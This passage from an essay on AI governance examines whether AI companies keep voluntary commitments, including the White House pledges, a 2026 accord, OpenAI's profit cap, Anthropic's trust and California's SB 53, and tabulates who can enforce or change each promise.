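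Governments have also obtained voluntary promises. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to commit to measures including outside testing and protecting their models against theft. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public conduct and found that they earned, on average, just over half of the available points. The average for protecting models against theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These security scores may be too low, since companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret.

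On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company that breaks its commitments is unlikely to be sued but may lose the president's favour, which Intel's directors feared enough to give up a tenth of their company.

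### Who can hold a company to its promise

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | As the stakes rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The distributor, in court | The company and the distributor together | No large AI company signed |
| OpenAI's profit cap | The non-profit's board and two attorneys general | The same board, if the attorneys general did not object | OpenAI replaced it with a 26% stake |
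| Anthropic's trust | The company and large, long-standing shareholders | Founders and employees together | The trust kept its board seats, and the founders gained a majority of other votes |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Nobody, unless a contract exists | Each founder | Too early to tell |
| Safety frameworks | California's attorney general, since January 2026 | The company | Anthropic and OpenAI loosened theirs |
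| White House accord | Nobody in court | The companies and the administration | Too early to tell |

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their promises when keeping them became expensive, usually citing competition. That argument may be sincere, and sometimes right, but a company can always make it. Where an outsider had legal power to object, as with OpenAI, the company had to negotiate and the public kept something substantial.

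The form of the promise also mattered. OpenAI's cap was a claim on profits that did not exist yet, and the company exchanged it for shares. The foundation now owns those shares, as it would under the version of the Windfall Clause that pays in shares from the start. OpenAI could take back or weaken the foundation's stake only with its consent or by issuing so many new shares that the old ones count for less. OpenAI's later offer of a stake to the government would have the same advantage if the government actually received the shares.

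California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A legislature could apply the same rule to companies' voluntary promises about profits without having to forecast profits, and could reserve the power to set minimum terms later. Companies might respond by promising less.
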